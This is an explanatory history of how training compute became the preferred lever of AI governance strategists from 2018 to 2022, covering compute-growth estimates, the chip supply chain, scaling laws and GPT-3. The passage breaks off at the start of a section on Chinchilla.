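# How compute became the favored lever of AI governance strategists, 2018–2022

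## What is compute, and why did AI strategists want a lever at all?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies came to believe that governments could control AI more easily through compute than through any other input. Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to steer how companies and states develop and use AI. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

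### From chip to model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by processing data and adjusting them to improve the program's performance at its task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long argument for compute governance, lists three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms specify what to do with the data, and compute is the processing power that carries out the calculations. Skilled people have to put these inputs together.

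The unit of compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on two numbers. Engineers rate a chip by how many operations it performs per second. They measure a training run, the computation that produces a model from data, by the total number of operations it takes. That total is the speed of the whole cluster of chips multiplied by the time it runs. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second needs a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had taken that many when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. Some papers count in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine doing 10¹⁵ a second performs in a day, roughly 10²⁰.

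Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A single chatbot answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model, but millions of people use chatbots, so the total is large. Google put inference at 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 through 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90 percent of its workload. The strategists were still interested mostly in training, because that is when a new and possibly dangerous ability first appears.

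Both stages run on AI chips, processors specialized for doing many simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images on screens. Neural networks need the same sort of parallel arithmetic. In 2012 three researchers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, used GPUs to train a network called AlexNet. AlexNet was the first entry in a well-known image-recognition contest with an error rate below 25 percent, and many people date the current AI boom from that result.

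An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches an AI developer. A designer such as Nvidia designs the circuits with specialized software, and typically owns no factory. It sends the plans to a fab, a factory that makes chips, usually one run by the Taiwanese company TSMC for the most advanced designs. The fab prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in layers, over hundreds of steps. Each generation of this technology is called a "process node" and has a name in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Fabs buy their machines from chipmaking equipment firms. The hardest machine to make prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), and in 2020 the Dutch firm ASML was the only company that sold it. Other firms then cut, test and package the chips. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google outside China, install thousands of them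 in data centers and rent out time on them. Among AI developers, Google and Meta own their chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic got theirs largely through partnerships with the cloud companies.

### What the strategists were afraid of

The first people interested in governing this chain were thinking about AI much stronger than what existed then. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, Dafoe (2018) held that AI would probably become superhuman at most important tasks within the century. He cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave about a 10 percent chance that machines would beat all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25 percent within two decades. He warned that nobody had shown these respondents to be good forecasters.

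Dafoe feared four outcomes. Cheap surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove. AI could upset the military balance enough to tempt a great power into a preventive war, possibly a nuclear one. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals did not match human values, and permanently lose control of them. Or competition could push every state and firm to give up what it valued in order to keep up. He described all four as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. For example, a company that takes a one-in-a-hundred risk with everyone's future bears very little of the expected harm itself.

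Races between developers made each of these worse. Safety work takes time, and a laboratory that stops to do it may lose to one that carries on, so each has a reason to skimp even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modeled this formally in 2013, and Dafoe drew on their model.

Dafoe asked readers to imagine that within a year a leading laboratory concludes that one big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic fields, such as cyber-operations or persuasion, in 6 to 24 months. In most cases, people outside the laboratory would not know. Sastry and colleagues point out that until late 2023 only the companies knew the details of their largest training runs, and the US government usually heard of a new model when the public did. Dafoe thought that good institutions could radically reduce the risks, and that without them perhaps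 "nothing short of a technical miracle" would be enough. Institutions need something to act on, so the strategists wanted a way for outsiders to slow, watch or steer AI development. The field came to call this a lever. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, sorts much of the field's work by which actors hold which levers.

The people who posed the problem this way cared most about the worst cases. Dafoe addressed his agenda to scholars and philanthropists who put extreme stakes first, though he noted that his focus did not imply that disaster was likely. Someone worried mainly about biased hiring software or lost jobs would have had much less reason to look for a lever on the largest training runs.

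### A small and connected group

Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study, in the words of its own history, "big-picture questions for human civilization", including human extinction. Oxford closed it in April 2024. Dafoe's group started at Yale in 2016, moved to Oxford in 2017, and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) within FHI in 2018. It has been an independent nonprofit since 2021, and compute governance is now one of its four main research questions. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 to study extinction-level threats.

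OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, employed policy researchers, including Miles Brundage, who came from FHI in 2018. In Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University to reach national security officials. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a program on risks from advanced AI, recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to launch it. Its first head was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Georgetown described it as the country's largest center on AI and policy in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

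These people had much of their conversation on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them came to rank AI catastrophe near the top of their priorities. LessWrong is an older discussion site about reasoning and AI. Arguments about hardware often appeared in posts on these two sites before they appeared in a report, if they appeared in one at all.

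The same names recur throughout this history. Dafoe's acknowledgments thank Brundage, Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, and a few months later Muehlhauser handled Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET. The 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, GovAI and CSER. This overlap helps explain how an idea could move so quickly from a forum post to a policy brief. It also means that agreement about chips among several of these organizations was weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would have been.

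### Hardware before 2018

Until then, hardly anyone writing about AI policy had paid much attention to chips. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the reports that governments and civil society groups had published in the preceding two years. The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists "more powerful computers" as one of three things behind recent progress, along with big data and better algorithms, but barely discusses computers beyond that. A companion research plan prioritized better hardware, but only because faster chips would speed up AI development. Hwang found the same pattern in reports from the European Union, the British parliament and the World Economic Forum. He was arguing that hardware deserved more notice, so he had a reason to stress the neglect, but the passages he quotes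 support him. Security officials already cared about semiconductors, but they had not yet connected that concern to the question of who should be able to build powerful AI.

Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, did think about hardware, and their main worry was "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines this as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software for one. If a human-level program needed a hundred chips and the world had ten million, a hundred thousand copies could run as soon as the program worked, without anyone building a new machine. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article for general readers in the journal *Think*, describes how this might happen. If computing power keeps doubling while the right algorithm proves "fiendishly difficult" to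 find, cheap machines pile up, and once the algorithm is found the AI population could quickly pass the human one.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that faster hardware was, on balance, a bad thing. Bostrom reasoned that more hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built. It would also make overhang larger and the eventual jump more sudden. Finally, it would give small projects a better chance, which he thought bad because they were less likely to be careful. When a LessWrong reading group discussed the argument in March 2015, in *Superintelligence 27*, some members disagreed. Bostrom had judged that the world already had enough computing for most good purposes, and one objection was that people could have said the same, wrongly, in the 1800s or the 1960s.

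The same concern led other people to want faster AI progress. They reasoned that if the best systems always used a large share of the world's chips, there would be no idle stock for a new algorithm to exploit, and change would come gradually. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a 2025 page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes this argument and calls acting on it "suicidal", because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe. So concern about overhang did not clearly favor any one policy on chips. The discussion was about how fast hardware should improve, and people hardly mentioned who made it or whether a government could stop them.

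The main exception is *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen was writing and revising by the early 2010s. Moore's law is the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Branwen pointed out that the trend depends on a handful of enormous chip factories, or fabs. By his count, fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty firms could produce at the old 130-nanometer node, but only five at 20 to 22 nanometers. A new fab had cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010. Fabs also use tens of megawatts of electricity and vast amounts of purified water, so one would be very hard to build in secret. He concluded that states, though not small groups, could slow the trend by regulating fabs. He credited a writer named Berglas with suggesting something similar from 2009 on.

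Branwen used the October 2011 floods in Thailand, then home to about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing, to show that damage to a concentrated industry can last. Prices rose sharply and did not return to the old trend once the factories reopened. By 2014 a dollar bought less than half the storage he had predicted, even after allowing for the setback. This suggests a lasting effect, but as he acknowledged, the industry was also merging down to three producers at the time, so the whole shortfall cannot be attributed to the floods. His claim that all existing fabs appeared to lie within US allies was also too sweeping, since he quoted a report about a fire at a Hynix chip plant in China.

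Branwen's essay contains much of the later case for compute governance, several years early, but he had a different use for the lever in mind. He wanted to know whether regulation could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain in software. Estimates of the computing power this required ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second. AI that people designed from scratch might need far less, if somebody found good enough algorithms, so slower chips could make it more likely that designed AI would come first. He declined to argue that anyone *should* slow chips down, noting that slower economic growth leads to more deaths among the poor.

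### The argument in four premises

What the earlier writers lacked was a reason to think that the amount of compute would decide how capable AI became. If the missing piece is a clever algorithm, then control over chips does little to determine who finds it or when. From 2018 on, the strategists came to believe that compute mattered much more than that, and the argument they arrived at comes down to four premises:

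1. The capability of an AI system depends heavily on how much compute goes into it.
2. Outsiders can see compute and count it.
3. A few suppliers control the advanced chips and the means of making them.
4. Governments would use control over compute well.

Compute is a useful lever if AI capability depends on it, chips are hard to hide, and there are few suppliers. If capability comes to depend on something else, a government can control every advanced chip and still miss the dangerous system. If chips are easy to hide, nobody can tell whether a developer is obeying the rules. If there are many suppliers, a buyer refused by one can go to another. Sastry and colleagues argue at length for versions of all three claims, and call compute detectable, quantifiable, "excludable" (an owner can keep others from using it) and the product of a very concentrated supply chain.

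The properties of chips can't show that governments would use power over compute well. A state that controls compute could use that control to make developers careful, but also to weaken a rival, protect favored companies or spy on what people run on their machines. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy and the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and say they disagree considerably among themselves about which of the mechanisms they describe, if any, would be desirable.

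## How fast was training compute growing, and how was that measured?

From 2018 to 2021, strategists who wanted to show how fast AI's use of compute was growing usually quoted OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on May 16, 2018. They estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That amount grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

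OpenAI first gave the doubling time of training compute as 3.5 months, and compared it with a version of Moore's law that doubles every 18 months, which would give a 12-fold increase over the same period. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) keeps that wording and also gives the doubling time of the line on the original chart, 3.43 months. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months was therefore only a change in rounding.

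Amodei and Hernandez chose compute partly because they thought it was "unusually quantifiable", while algorithms and data were hard to track. They counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of individual chips or the size of data centers, because they expected compute per model to correlate best with how powerful the best systems were. It seemed to them that more compute improved performance fairly predictably, a relationship other researchers later described with formulas known as scaling laws.

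Faster chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and companies agreeing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results on the chart used one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years, large projects used 10 to 100. By 2018, the biggest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy.

### Two ways to count

Amodei and Hernandez wanted the number of operations a training run actually performed, which is smaller than the number its chips could have performed at full speed. When a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the arithmetic. Passing one example through a network takes a known number of multiply-and-add steps, and each step is two operations. The network then has to be adjusted by working backward through it, and they put the cost of both passes at three times the cost of the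 forward pass alone. The total is therefore:

multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × number of times through the data

AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds to process an image, and its developers ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times. Counting two operations per multiply-add, and tripling the total to include the backward pass, gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Amodei and Hernandez reported this as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

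When a paper lacked that detail, they worked from the hardware and the time. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 GPUs, and each of these could in theory perform 0.00158 petaflop/s, or 1.58 trillion operations a second. From OpenAI's own experience, Amodei and Hernandez assumed that a GPU in training achieves about a third of its theoretical speed:

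2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × ⅓ ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two methods' estimates for AlexNet differ by about 7 percent. Other estimates were less precise. For a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, counting operations gave 22 petaflop/s-days and estimating from the hardware gave 31. The production model of Google's translation system was known to have needed between 10 and 100 times the compute of the model that could be estimated directly, so the estimate used the geometric mean, about 32 times.

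OpenAI's "AI and Compute" aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three. An error of that size barely changes the estimated growth rate. If AlphaGo Zero had used a third of the compute estimated, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would rise from about 3.4 months to about 3.7.

The method depended on what developers chose to publish. Amodei and Hernandez left out systems whose papers gave too little information, and in most cases they checked their estimates with the people who had built the systems. A regulator would have had a much harder time estimating the compute used by a company that published nothing.

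The choice of systems affected the result more than the arithmetic did. Amodei and Hernandez picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate it. Their appendix lists important work that used very little compute, such as *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's 1,860. The chart also included DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that played Atari games and used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute. A low point near the start of a series makes a fitted line steeper.

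### Bottleneck or tsunami

The estimate that training compute was doubling every 3.5 months reached Congress within weeks. In June 2018, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman cited it to two House subcommittees in arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might come sooner than most people expected (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). When Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why he expected faster progress than the Government Accountability Office did, Brockman cited the figure again, IPWatchdog (2018) reported. He expected compute to grow substantially every year for at least five more years, and spoke of an "incoming tsunami of compute".

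Brockman inferred from the trend that compute was "rapidly becoming" less of a bottleneck on AI, whereas the later case for governing compute depends on it staying scarce enough for a supplier to withhold. He asked Congress to measure AI progress and to lay foundations for international coordination, and proposed nothing about chips.

Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) estimated how long spending could sustain the trend. At a 3.5-month doubling time, compute grows about tenfold a year. The price of a unit of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey guessed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including trial runs. A technology company that put its whole research budget of about $20 billion into one experiment could keep pace for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government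 could do so for five or six years by spending 1 percent of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Special-purpose chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years, and called Brockman's five-year forecast bold because private companies would no longer be able to keep pace by then.

In the more alarming half of his post, Carey considered what the trend would pass before it stopped. Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a human brain vary enormously, but their median is about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Running at that rate for 18 years, the length of a human childhood, would take roughly 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. Carey did not claim that this much compute would be enough for a machine to think like an 18-year-old, which would also take a learning algorithm as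 efficient as the brain's, and similar data and built-in knowledge. He also noted that AlphaGo Zero had needed the equivalent of about 300 years of Go games to become superhuman, so machines might need far more than the equivalent of one childhood.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, published in December 2018, Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought the data should make people less optimistic about future AI progress, not more. If compute had been growing faster than anyone realized, then the progress since 2012 had taken more compute than anyone realized, and each doubling had produced less progress. The growth would also be harder to sustain than people had assumed. Garfinkel pointed out that when research spending soars in other fields, such as drug development, observers normally take it as bad news about future discoveries, so anyone who treated AI differently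 needed to give a reason. He allowed that such reasons might exist and suggested that the brain estimates could supply one, though he doubted that anyone could make that argument fully convincing.

In his last footnote, Garfinkel asked whose compute matters. The OpenAI data are plainly relevant if progress depends on what the single richest team can do, but they imply little if it depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has, because the chart covered only the best-funded projects. Similarly, a governance rule about the largest training runs would miss most of what typical researchers do. CSET later surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and its *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI* used their answers to question whether compute was the key bottleneck. But the richest team was still the right one to watch for people who feared the first appearance of a very powerful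 system.

The critics were close to the people they criticized. Carey and Garfinkel both thanked Hernandez for his help. Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, where both replies appeared, and Amodei and Hernandez had thanked her in their own work.

### The rate comes down

In 2019, OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 in an addendum by Girish Sastry, later the lead author of the 2024 paper on governing compute, and others. They estimated that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, though the estimates for those years were accurate only to within a factor of ten. The faster growth after 2012 looked like a sharp break with the past, but OpenAI still thought it hard to be confident that it would stop.

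By early 2021, growth in the largest training runs had slowed sharply. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov (2021) added recent large systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest run had doubled less than once in three years, after doubling about ten times in the previous three. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Returning to the trend line in February 2021 would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

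Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer on a summer fellowship at Stanford, recalculated the rate that year with more systems. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) called OpenAI's post the best analysis then available, three years after it appeared. Heim's dataset held 57 systems going back to 1957. His summary of the series gives a doubling time of 6.2 months for the 45 systems from 2012 to mid-2021. When he restricted the data to the period OpenAI had covered, he got 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's own estimate. When a reader asked why the longer period gave a slower rate, Heim replied that it was probably a mixture of a real slowdown and differences in which systems he and OpenAI had included.

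The fullest study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, February 2022), covered 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months after that, or every 5.7 months if the count starts in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues also thought they saw a separate group of very large models that began with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, used about a hundred times more compute than their contemporaries, and doubled in compute only every 9.9 months.

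| Estimate | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth over four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | about 18,000 times |
| Heim | 2012–mid-2021 | 45 | 6.2 months | about 210 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | about 340 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | about 29 times |

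The separate group of very large models explains OpenAI's figure. Amodei and Hernandez had fitted one line through ordinary systems in the early years and very large ones at the end, with AlphaGo Zero at the top right of their chart. Over the same dates, Sevilla and colleagues also found fast growth, with a doubling time of 3.7 months and a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. They were less sure that the largest models formed a separate group. They had picked out those models by eye, then chosen a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. However, moving the threshold changed the large models' doubling time by less than two months.

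They offered four possible reasons why compute growth had slowed for the largest models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building clusters for very large runs, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. The last reason makes it harder to judge the frontier from the data, because the apparent slowdown may partly reflect companies publishing less. The estimates also cover only the final training run, leaving out earlier trial runs, which can use a lot of compute.

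### When the line would hit a wall

A month before that study appeared, CSET published Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), which has the same title as OpenAI's post. Lohn and Musser estimated what training would cost if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, using the prices Google charged cloud customers for its own AI chips. A model on the trendline would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. The cost would have passed the $13.25 billion spent to find the Higgs boson by May 2023, and that of a year of the Apollo program, taken as the same share of today's economy, by October 2024. In June 2026, one training run would have cost more than US GDP.

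Cheaper chips would delay the crossing only slightly at this rate of growth. It would move to November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

Chip supply implied an even earlier end to the trend. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year. If the trend had continued, a model finished in December 2025 would have needed every chip in the world's data centers for three years. Their count was rough, partly because they assumed that data centers received the same share of Nvidia's chips as they contributed to its revenue, though data center chips cost far more than gaming ones. But a supply ten times larger would have delayed the end by only a year.

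They gave no date for the engineering obstacle, though they called it arguably the main one. The largest models no longer fit on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was spread over 280 GPUs, which had to constantly exchange results. As the number of chips grows, each spends more of its time waiting for the others.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken. GPT-3 supported this conclusion, since it used less than a fifth of the trendline value for its release date, about 20,000 petaflop/s-days. That shortfall does not fit well with their report's statement that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. Still, they were right that the old rate could not last. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described compute for the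 largest models as still growing in the early 2020s, but more slowly.

Their recommendations did not support the case for compute as a lever. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and skilled people, so they advised the government to invest in talent instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

### Eighteen thousand or 256

Small differences in doubling time produce huge differences in a forecast. Over four years, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows roughly 18,000-fold, while one that doubles every six months grows 256-fold. Starting from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, the faster rate gives a training run of about 33 million petaflop/s-days by October 2021, and the slower rate gives one of about 480,000. At Carey's price of $10 million, with no fall in the cost of chips, the first run would cost $180 billion and the second about $2.6 billion.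 Only a government could consider paying for the first, while a large technology company could afford the second.

The models companies had built by then were far smaller than either. Megatron-Turing NLG, which came out in October 2021, was the largest model so far in the data behind the 2022 study, with about four times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. That figure is an estimate because its developers did not report how long they had trained it. Four times the compute in four years is a doubling every two years, which is the speed of Moore's law.

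The comparison is a little unfair to both forecasts, because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. An earlier version, AlphaGo Master, had used 22 times more compute than anything before it, and AlphaGo Zero roughly doubled that within the year. When Sevilla and colleagues left out both programs, the compute record doubled about every seven and a half months after 2016. A trendline fitted through all the systems also passes below the highest points. Lohn and Musser's trendline gave just over a million petaflop/s-days for the end of 2021, not 33 million, but that is still about a hundred times more than anyone is known to have used. Compute for the smaller milestone systems kept growing fast, doubling every 4.2 months after 2017, but from a much lower starting point. The 3.4-month figure was badly wrong as a forecast of the largest runs, which is what the strategists wanted it for.

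For people worried about dangerous AI, the growth rate of training compute determines how much time there is to prepare. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, compute grows about 130-fold in the meantime if it doubles every 3.4 months, and 16-fold if it doubles every six months. Amodei and Hernandez called it "critical" to start work on safety and malicious use immediately. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Congress in June 2019 that AI might progress faster than people expected, because people are bad at imagining what a 300,000-fold increase means. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, added that the weaknesses of AI systems would also scale up unless developers found smarter algorithms and were better governed. He warned that economic forces could change the trend, and proposed that the government measure and forecast AI much as it forecasts the weather.

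Corrections to the growth estimate came between February 2021 and February 2022. CSET had already published its introduction to AI chips (April 2020) and its study of the semiconductor supply chain (January 2021), so people were planning around chips while the faster estimate was still standard. The slower estimate changed few minds about whether hardware mattered. Even with a six-month doubling time, compute was growing several times faster than Moore's law, and Sevilla, Heim and their colleagues ended their paper by stressing the "strategic importance" of hardware and of the engineers who could use it.

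## Why did strategists expect more compute to keep producing more capable AI?

The growth in training compute showed how much companies were willing to spend, but not that the spending made AI more capable, since a company can use ten times as many chips and get a model that is hardly better. Between roughly the spring of 2019 and the summer of 2020, most strategists came to believe that more compute did produce more capable models, in large part because of a short essay about the history of AI.

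### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge, and "by a large margin". The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had spent years trying to build in a human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

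Sutton argued that researchers work as if the compute available to them will stay the same. If it did, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. Adding knowledge helps for a while and then stops helping, while computers get much cheaper.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to a different place in the process. The image-recognition networks that Sutton admired could recognize an object anywhere in a picture because people had designed them to, and a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation to train. People also choose the network and assemble its training data. When they leave something out, the network can make silly mistakes. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit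 sign, though any driver knows that stop signs are red. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing, so nobody could count on cheap computation to fix such problems.

He also complained that only very large companies could now pay for the biggest training runs, which he thought was no way to make progress in the long term. A strategist looking for a lever could see this as an advantage, because a few large companies are easier to watch than every university department. Sutton's essay supports such a strategist less than it seems to, because Sutton, like Brockman in his testimony, assumed that compute would become plentiful. Sutton also chose his examples to make a point, and they did not show how much improvement a given amount of compute would produce.

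### A formula for improvement

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated how language models improve with more compute. They trained many of these models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They scored each model by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A lower loss means better prediction.

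When they gave the models enough text and chose the best model size for each budget, the loss L fell with training compute C along a smooth curve:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, where C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days

With one petaflop/s-day of compute, the formula gives a loss of about 2.66. With ten, it gives about 2.37, which is 11 percent lower because 10 to the power −0.05 is about 0.89. The geometric average of the probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from about 7 percent to about 9 percent. Every further tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by another 11 percent, so halving it takes about a million times more compute. The paper also contains a cruder fit with an exponent of 0.057, but Kaplan and colleagues said that predictions should use 0.050.

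These returns diminish steeply, but people were encouraged because the curve held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of bending. A developer could therefore train small, cheap models, fit the curve, and have a good idea of how well a very expensive model would predict text before paying for it. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

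That looks like quantitative support for Sutton's lesson, though one result in the paper supports Brooks. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of language network, and found that they matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones. Adding compute to transformers worked very well, but researchers first had to invent that architecture.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained the curve, and they knew it would eventually flatten because nobody can predict text perfectly. Two of their equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, because their recipe added training text too slowly to support the improvement they predicted. GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, used about a third of that compute.

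### From lower loss to new abilities

Predicting web pages well is not dangerous in itself, and Kaplan and colleagues said that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. GPT-3 was the first big test. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The loss stayed close to the curve as compute grew by another factor of 100.

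They then gave the models tasks they had not been specifically trained to do, usually with a few worked examples in the prompt. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. The largest model, GPT-3, answered 71 percent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, slightly more than the best specialized system, which could look things up. People asked to tell short machine-written news articles from human ones were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest model and 52 percent with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50. Other researchers had recently argued that scaling was yielding diminishing returns, because doubling a model's size had added only 1.5 percentage points on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3, about ten times larger than its predecessors, added eight points.

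There was also a plausible reason to expect new abilities to keep appearing as the loss fell. Text covers so many subjects that a model has to learn something about them to keep getting better at predicting it. For example, being able to add helps a model predict what follows "48 plus 76 is". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion of GPT-3 in which participants found it remarkable that its abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected this to continue in models much larger than GPT-3.

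The formula predicts only a model's average loss, so the inference from it to more capable AI is much weaker. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80 percent of the three-digit ones, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10 percent of anything harder. GPT-3 was not just recalling memorized answers, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Someone with the smaller models and the formula could have predicted GPT-3's loss quite accurately without knowing that it would be able to add.

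Other abilities did not appear at all. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the eight models could restore a word spelled backward. Brown and colleagues thought that scaling up text prediction alone was "likely to hit limits", and that developers would need to add another method, such as learning from human feedback.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper written partly for policymakers, describes the same combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. It argues that predictable loss encourages companies to build such models quickly, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate the consequences of releasing them. Strategists had reason to watch the largest training runs closely because nobody could predict what the resulting models would be able to do. For the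 same reason, they could not tie a particular amount of compute to a particular danger.

### Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues had also advised developers on how to divide compute between model size and training text, but this advice turned out to be wrong. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey, attributes the development of large models such as GPT-3 to this conclusion. Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but their developers trained both on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3.

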